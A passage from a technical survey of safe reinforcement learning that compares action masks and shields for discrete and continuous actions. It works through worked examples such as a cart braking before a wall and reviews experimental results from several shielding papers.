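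Here π(a) is the action's probability without a mask, and the other two are its probabilities with the true and the predicted mask. The program scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Before scaling, if the predictor wrongly rules out an action that the network would choose with probability 0.9, that mistake weighs more than ten times as much as the same mistake about an action with probability 0.05.

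The table gives the average return in Craftax for three types of network. In the last column, the predictor was trained with equal weights for all actions:

| Network | No mask in training | Predictor, true mask in test | Predictor, predicted mask in test | Equal weights, predicted mask in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 26.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 13.7 |
| With memory | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
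| Largest | 43.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 21.2 |

The weights clearly matter. In Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments, doing without the true mask lowers an agent's score from 48.8 to 43.2, a loss of about 11%. They conclude that the loss is only 2%, which is misleading because they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of an agent trained without any mask.

The comparison also calls the predictor's usefulness into question, since Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that their method only matches an agent trained without masks, which needs neither a mask nor a prediction. They point out, however, that a person can inspect the predicted mask and correct its mistakes.

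A predicted mask is a poor substitute for a shield when safety matters. Zabounidis and colleagues report an accuracy of 99%. If that means one wrong answer in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, a mask for 43 actions contains at least one mistake in about a third of all steps. Mistakes usually do little harm in Craftax, where most invalid actions have no effect. In the corridor, wrongly allowing east at B even once lets the agent walk into the pit. The weights don't reflect this difference, because they measure how much a mistake changes the agent's behaviour, not how much harm it does. A designer could demand more than the 50% confidence that Zabounidis and colleagues require before allowing an action, which would let fewer unsafe actions through but block more useful ones.

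### Why masked agents failed completely in one game

Agents trained with an ordinary mask and no predictor scored about −0.9 in Craftax once they lost the mask, whereas Huang and Ontañón's agents in µRTS had kept between 43% and 84% of their return. One likely reason is that the µRTS mask covered only two of the eight parts of an order, so the network had to learn the rest without it, while the Craftax mask covers every action. Training was also 2,000 times longer in Craftax, which gave the scores of masked actions far more time to drift. Wasted turns also do more harm in Craftax, because an agent that does nothing useful eventually starves or gets killed.

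None of this fully explains a score of −0.9. An agent choosing among the 43 actions at random would pick a valid one 12% to 19% of the time and should occasionally achieve something. Yet all three networks scored almost exactly the same, with hardly any variation between runs. In the simpler MiniHack corridor, the return fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3, so those agents still reached the goal sometimes.

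The scores may be so uniform because of the test itself. If an untrained predictor supplied the masks, it could have blocked nearly every useful action. Running the same agents in Craftax with all 43 actions available would show whether the masks were the cause.

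## Why discrete actions are easier to verify than continuous ones (from 2022)

A program with a correct model of a finite grid world can check every action in every state. A nine-by-nine grid with one opponent has 6,561 combinations of positions. If the agent has four moves, there are 26,244 state-action pairs. Solving the safety game takes finitely many passes and gives an exact list of the actions that keep the agent in the winning region.

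Each additional variable multiplies the length of this list. A drone that flies in a vertical plane has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for how fast the tilt is changing. With 100 values for each, there are 100⁶ = 10¹² states, and a table with a single yes or no per state would fill 125 gigabytes. The number of joint actions multiplies in the same way with each added robot.

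Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety through Permissibility*, say that computing a shield in advance takes time exponential in the number of state and action dimensions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the time is exponential in the number of discrete states, but they probably mean state variables, since solving a safety game takes time linear in the number of states and transitions.

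### A cart in front of a wall

A continuous variable has infinitely many values, so no table can list them. But it matters whether the states, the actions, or both are continuous. Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. Every second, the cart moves forward by v and then changes its speed by a, which the agent chooses between −0.5 and 0.5. The speed can't fall below zero, and the cart crashes if d falls below zero.

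With full braking, a cart at 1 metre per second rolls 1 metre, then half a metre, and stops. Its stopping distance is therefore 1.5 metres. In general it is

D(v) = v + (v − 0.5) + (v − 1) + …

where the sum includes only positive terms. The cart can avoid a crash as long as d is at least D(v).

Now suppose the agent has only three actions, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At d = 3 and v = 1, the cart will be 2 metres from the wall a second later, whatever the agent does. The actions lead to speeds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with stopping distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 metres, so the mask allows the first two and blocks the third. The program needs three checks, even though the state is continuous. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work for such a mask grows only linearly with the number of actions. They list two studies of adaptive cruise control in which Fulton and Platzer masked discrete actions in a continuous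 world, using mathematical proofs to decide which actions were safe.

If the agent may choose any number a between −0.5 and 0.5, the program can't check the choices one by one, so it has to solve an inequality. For positive a, the stopping distance after the next second is 1.5 + 3a, which must be at most 2. The safe actions are therefore all the numbers from −0.5 to 1/6, or about 0.17.

The finite list is easier to check, but it leaves out useful actions. An acceleration of 0.1 is safe here, but the agent with three actions can't choose it. Politowicz and colleagues had to replace continuous steering with five actions to run a precomputed shield in a lane-keeping simulation. The shielded agent learned to drive fairly well but did worse than an agent that steered continuously and used their own method, in which the designer lists the forbidden actions by hand. They suspect that the shielded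 agent relied too much on its shield, though the coarser steering may also have hurt its performance. Krasowski and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a 2022 driving study by Wang, in which a masked agent with three actions reached its goals less often than an agent with continuous actions.

### When the passes never end

The cart's stopping distance has a simple formula. Most continuous systems have no known formula of this kind, and solving a safety game for them may take infinitely many passes. Suppose an aircraft's deviation from its course doubles at every step and must never exceed 1. The first pass removes all deviations above 1/2, the next removes those above 1/4, and so on. The only safe deviation is 0, but any finite number of passes leaves others in the set. A shield based on that set would let the agent into states where it can't avoid an eventual violation.

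Programs for continuous worlds usually approximate the winning region from the inside. They look for a set with a simple shape, such as a box or a polygon, and prove that it is a control invariant set, meaning that from every point in it some action keeps the agent inside. The set may leave out some safe states, so the shield may reject safe actions, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

Checking an action also requires knowing where that action could lead, given wind and other disturbances. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible next state, though it may also include states that cannot occur.

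Krasowski and colleagues describe the next states by a zonotope, a shape that consists of a centre c and a few arrows g₁, g₂ and so on:

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, with every β between −1 and 1

In a plane, two arrows produce a parallelogram and three produce a hexagon. Each flat side of the safe set has its own inequality. Suppose one side requires x ≤ 10, the centre lies at x = 9.2, and the arrows extend 0.5 and 0.2 in that direction. The zonotope then reaches x = 9.9 at most, so the action passes this check. If it passes the check for every side, it is safe for every disturbance the model allows.

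The shape used to represent a safe set affects accuracy and computation time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older method, can handle safe sets of any shape, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible for more than four. Methods based on zonotopes and similar shapes usually take polynomial time, but they fit some safe sets badly. Even so, converting the safe set into a list of flat sides took too much computation for systems with many variables.

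In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall (2024) gives probabilistic safety bounds, which are weaker than hard ones, and tests the method in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks.

### Dividing the state into cells

Another approach divides the continuous state space into cells and solves an ordinary safety game on them. Its safety depends on how the program computes the transitions from each cell.

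Suppose the cart's distance cells are 1 metre wide and its speed cells are "standing still", "above 0 and up to 1", "above 1 and up to 2", and so on. Testing only the midpoint of each cell can mark an unsafe action as safe. In the cell nearest the wall with speeds above 0 and up to 1, the midpoint is d = 0.5 and v = 0.5. From there, a cart under full braking stops exactly at the wall, so the program marks braking as safe for the whole cell. But a cart at d = 0.2 and v = 1 is in the same cell, and it crashes even under full braking.

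A sound abstraction must include every cell that the cart could reach from any point in the current one. From speeds of up to 1, full braking leads to speeds between 0 and 0.5. The cart may then be standing still, or it may be in the same speed cell and one distance cell closer to the wall. In the safety game, the environment can choose the second outcome every time, so the cart can hit the wall even under constant full braking. A real cart would stop within two seconds, but the cells are too coarse to represent this. The winning region therefore contains only states in which the cart is standing still, and the shield blocks every action that would move it.

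Halving the speed cells solves the problem. Full braking now takes the cart from "above 0.5 and up to 1" to "above 0 and up to 0.5" and then to a standstill. The shield accepts a cart moving at up to 1 metre per second if it is at least 2 metres from the wall. This is still more cautious than necessary, because the fastest cart in the cell needs only 1.5 metres to stop and one at 0.6 metres per second needs only 0.7. Halving the distance cells as well would reduce the required distance to 1.5 metres.

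Smaller cells quickly increase the computation needed. Halving the cell width along each variable multiplies the number of cells by 4 for the cart, which has two variables, and by 64 for a drone with six.

### A hypersonic aircraft on a grid

Rastgoftar controls the simulated hypersonic aircraft by dividing its four continuous state variables (altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass) into about 10,000 cells, an average of ten values per variable. With the 20 actions, that makes about 200,000 cell-action pairs, which a computer can easily check. The hard limits are on dynamic pressure, aerodynamic load, heating and speed, which has to stay between Mach 4 and Mach 15.

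For each pair, the program simulates one step from a single representative state. It allows the action if the next state respects the limits and lies in a cell from which the aircraft can continue safely. The passes end, and the answer is exact for the 10,000-cell model. It isn't a proof for the aircraft, because the aircraft is almost never exactly at a representative state. Like the carts at different points of a cell, two aircraft in the same cell may end up in different cells after the same action.

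Rastgoftar nevertheless concludes that the aircraft stays within viable states "at all times". The training procedure includes a reset for episodes that end by violating a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if this were guaranteed.

A sound version would compute the set of next states for the whole cell and allow the action only if every cell containing one of those states is safe. With about ten values per variable, such a mask might leave the aircraft few actions or none. Testing the 20 actions during the flight, from the aircraft's measured state, would take less computation. It would check the next step more accurately, but the list of safe cells would still depend on the representative states.

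### Replacing, projecting and rescaling

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods for keeping an agent inside a known safe set: replacement and projection, which are post-shields, and masking, which is a pre-shield.

Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, chosen either at random or by a trusted backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. With a finite set of actions, "closest" often has no clear meaning, since north is no closer to east than to west.

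For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a mask that squeezes the agent's whole range into the safe interval:

executed action = s₁ + (a − r₁) × (s₂ − s₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the ends of the full range, and s₁ and s₂ are the ends of the safe interval. The table shows what each method does with two requests from the agent at d = 3 and v = 1, where the safe interval runs from −0.5 to 0.17:

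| Method | Agent asks for 0.4 | Agent asks for 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | any number from −0.5 to 0.17 | 0 |
| Backup controller | −0.5 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.17 | 0 |
| Rescaling mask | 0.1 | −0.17 |

The rescaling mask changes the second request even though it was already safe. A mask for discrete actions never changes a safe request. The agent can learn to use the rescaled numbers, but their meaning changes from state to state.

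Krasowski and colleagues also require the safe interval to have the same centre as the full range. In the example, this shrinks the interval to between −0.17 and 0.17, which rules out hard braking. If the cart is moving at 1 metre per second and is only 2 metres from the wall, it has to slow down by at least 0.25, so no interval centred on zero is safe. The formula works without this requirement.

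Projection has a different weakness, because it puts every unsafe request exactly on the edge of the safe set. After the projected action in the table, the cart is 2 metres from the wall at 1.17 metres per second, and full braking is the only safe action left, so a tiny rounding error could leave none. Krasowski and colleagues saw both problems in their experiments, where a few unsafe requests in a row quickly made the safe set very small, and small numerical errors made the search for the closest safe action fail.

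Projection is fast if the safe set has flat sides and the distance is Euclidean. Many researchers define the safe set with a control barrier function, which scores every state and limits how quickly the score may worsen near the edge. Such functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move. An alternative is model predictive control, which searches for a short sequence of actions that ends in a region already known to be safe. If it finds none, it continues with the previous sequence.

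### Comparing the methods on a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on an upright pendulum and on a drone that had to hold its position in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. Every method used the same control invariant set, so differences in the results come from how the methods correct the agent, not from differences in their safe sets. They trained five algorithms ten times each. DQN and one version of PPO chose from a finite list of actions, while TD3, SAC and another version of PPO used continuous actions.

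None of the protected agents ever broke the safety rule. In the final tests with the drone, the unprotected agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% and scored between −0.86 and −0.90, where 0 is the best score. Unprotected PPO with a finite list of actions scored −0.11 and had no violations in those tests. For PPO on this task, choosing from a list seems to have made learning much easier even without protection.

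The table gives average scores for the protected drones:

| Method | PPO, continuous | TD3, continuous | DQN, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.16 | −0.15 |

Masking did best with TD3 and worst with PPO and DQN. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement earned the most reward during training, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it as simple and effective. Their advice is reasonable for similar tasks but may not hold elsewhere, because the ranking changes so much between algorithms. The DQN result varied widely between tests, so it is weak evidence against masking discrete actions.

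They also compared ways of learning from a corrected action. The agent can learn from the action it originally chose, with or without a penalty, or from the action that was executed. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend learning from the executed action, but this worked badly with PPO. With discrete actions and random replacement, PPO scored −0.42 this way and still needed a correction on 82% of steps. It scored −0.13 when it learned from its original choice, and −0.11 with an added penalty. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, which replacements are not. TD3 can learn from actions from any source, and its scores differed little, at −0.18, −0.19 and −0.21.

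### Masks with other shapes

Safe actions often don't form a box. Suppose a drone has two controls, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1, and the safe actions form the diamond |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 1. The largest box inside it with the same centre limits each control to between −0.5 and 0.5, so it covers half of the diamond's area and excludes safe actions such as (0.9, 0).

In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues extend masking to convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes, and propose three masks.

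The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the agent's chosen action and reduces the action's distance from the centre in proportion. If the agent chooses (0.8, 0.4), the line leaves the diamond at two thirds of the distance at which it leaves the full square, so the mask multiplies both numbers by two thirds to give about (0.53, 0.27).

The generator mask describes the safe set as a zonotope and lets the agent choose the β values. The diamond has the arrows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If the agent chooses 0.8 and 0.4, the result is

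0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5) = (0.6, 0.2)

For a hexagon, the agent would have to choose three numbers to set two, and different choices could lead to the same action. The method treats the agent's choice as normally distributed. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the program has to clip the β values to between −1 and 1 to keep the action inside the safe set.

For continuous actions, the distributional mask is the method most similar to the softmax mask for discrete actions. It sets the probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest. Scaling up takes one sum over the allowed actions when actions are discrete, but an integral over the safe set when they are continuous. This integral has no simple formula, and the program needs a long random walk inside the set to draw each action.

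The masks also differ in how they affect training. Stolz and colleagues prove that the ray mask doesn't change the form of the policy gradient. The mask pairs every action in the full range with exactly one safe action, and the pairing doesn't depend on the network. A programmer can therefore build the ray mask into the environment without changing the learning algorithm.

The gradient for the distributional mask needs an extra term for the integral. Stolz and colleagues couldn't compute this term, so they left it out. Their program therefore samples with the mask but updates without it, the same mismatch as in Huang and Ontañón's naive masking. They think this may explain why agents with this mask learned slightly less well.

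### What the shapes achieve

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times on each of four tasks. In Seeker, the task closest to a grid world, a point moves freely across a plane to a goal and has to avoid a round obstacle on the way. Two tasks involve holding a drone steady, in two or three dimensions. In Walker2D, a simulated robot learns to walk with a limit on the total power of its six joints, and an episode ends when the agent exceeds it. The table gives the average returns after training:

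| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Random replacement did about as well as the masks for both drones, but much worse in Seeker and Walker2D. Stolz and colleagues conclude from the first three tasks that masking works better when the safe set isn't too small. The safe set covered 70% of all actions in Seeker but only 28% and 25% for the drones. Walker2D doesn't fit this explanation, because only about 8% of actions were within its power limit and the masks had their biggest lead there. One difference is that Walker2D has the same limit in every state, so the mask never changes.

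Boxes would not have worked for the two-dimensional drone. Its rotation depends on the difference between the two controls and its vertical movement depends on their sum, and the program often found no suitable box. In the earlier study by Krasowski and colleagues, the drone had separate controls for thrust and tilt, which may have suited a box better.

In Walker2D, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a mask, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long. The number of steps in its random walk grows with the cube of the number of controls. The generator mask did worse than the ray mask, possibly because the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six joints. An agent not held to the power limit walked slightly better than the one with the ray mask, but its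 actions almost always exceeded the limit.

All three masks require a convex set of allowed actions. If an obstacle is straight ahead, the agent may be able to pass it on the left or on the right. A convex set that contains both directions also contains straight ahead, so the mask has to exclude the left or the right. A mask for discrete actions can allow both and block only straight ahead.

### Proving that a safe action exists

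In a finite game, repeatedly removing states that have no safe action ensures that the shield always has a safe action to offer. With continuous states, someone has to prove this for infinitely many states at once.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) calls this property realizability and compares how different methods deal with it. A list of if-then conditions can block an unsafe action, but can only replace it with a default action, which may not be available. A solver such as Z3, which searches for numbers that satisfy a set of formulas, can find a better substitute if one exists, but it can't guarantee that one always will. If the formulas for the cart require only that it doesn't crash in the next second, the solver will let it speed up until it can no longer brake hard enough to avoid a crash.

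Kim and colleagues credit the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues with solving this problem for finite worlds. In their comparison, they also say that those shields cannot handle rules about the past and are too slow to run in real time. These criticisms are hard to understand, since the bomb rule depends on the past and the shield only looks up its answer in a precomputed list.

One way to state rules for continuous worlds is LTL modulo theories, in which the basic statements can be comparisons between numbers. Suppose a drone must always fly faster than 1 to stay in the air, and slower than a limit that the environment announces at each step:

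G (speed > 1 and speed < limit)

A program for ordinary LTL would treat the two comparisons as unrelated statements that the agent can always make true together. No speed makes both true if the limit is 0.8, so the program has to work out which combinations are possible. For every limit above 1, some speed makes both statements true, and for every other limit, none does. The infinitely many limits therefore fall into two groups, and the program can solve a finite safety game in which the environment chooses a group. If the limit is always above 1, the agent wins, and during the flight a solver only has to find a suitable speed, such as 1.1 for a limit of 1.2.

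The answer changes if the drone can fly only at whole-number speeds. If the limit is 2 or less, no whole number lies strictly between 1 and the limit, so the agent can't obey the rule, even though a speed of 1.5 would satisfy it when the limit is 2. A finite list of actions is easier to verify, but it may contain no safe action even when a continuous range does.

This grouping works if every comparison concerns a single step. The cart's distance from the wall depends on its distance and speed a second earlier, so a rule for the cart has to relate numbers from different steps. Such rules can describe computer programs with counters, and no algorithm can decide all of them. Kim and colleagues list a 2023 method by Rodríguez and Sánchez that works with continuous states and can supply its own safe action, but doesn't check the action the agent chose. It is also too slow to run in real time.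 Kim and colleagues regard the time needed to find a safe alternative action as an open problem.
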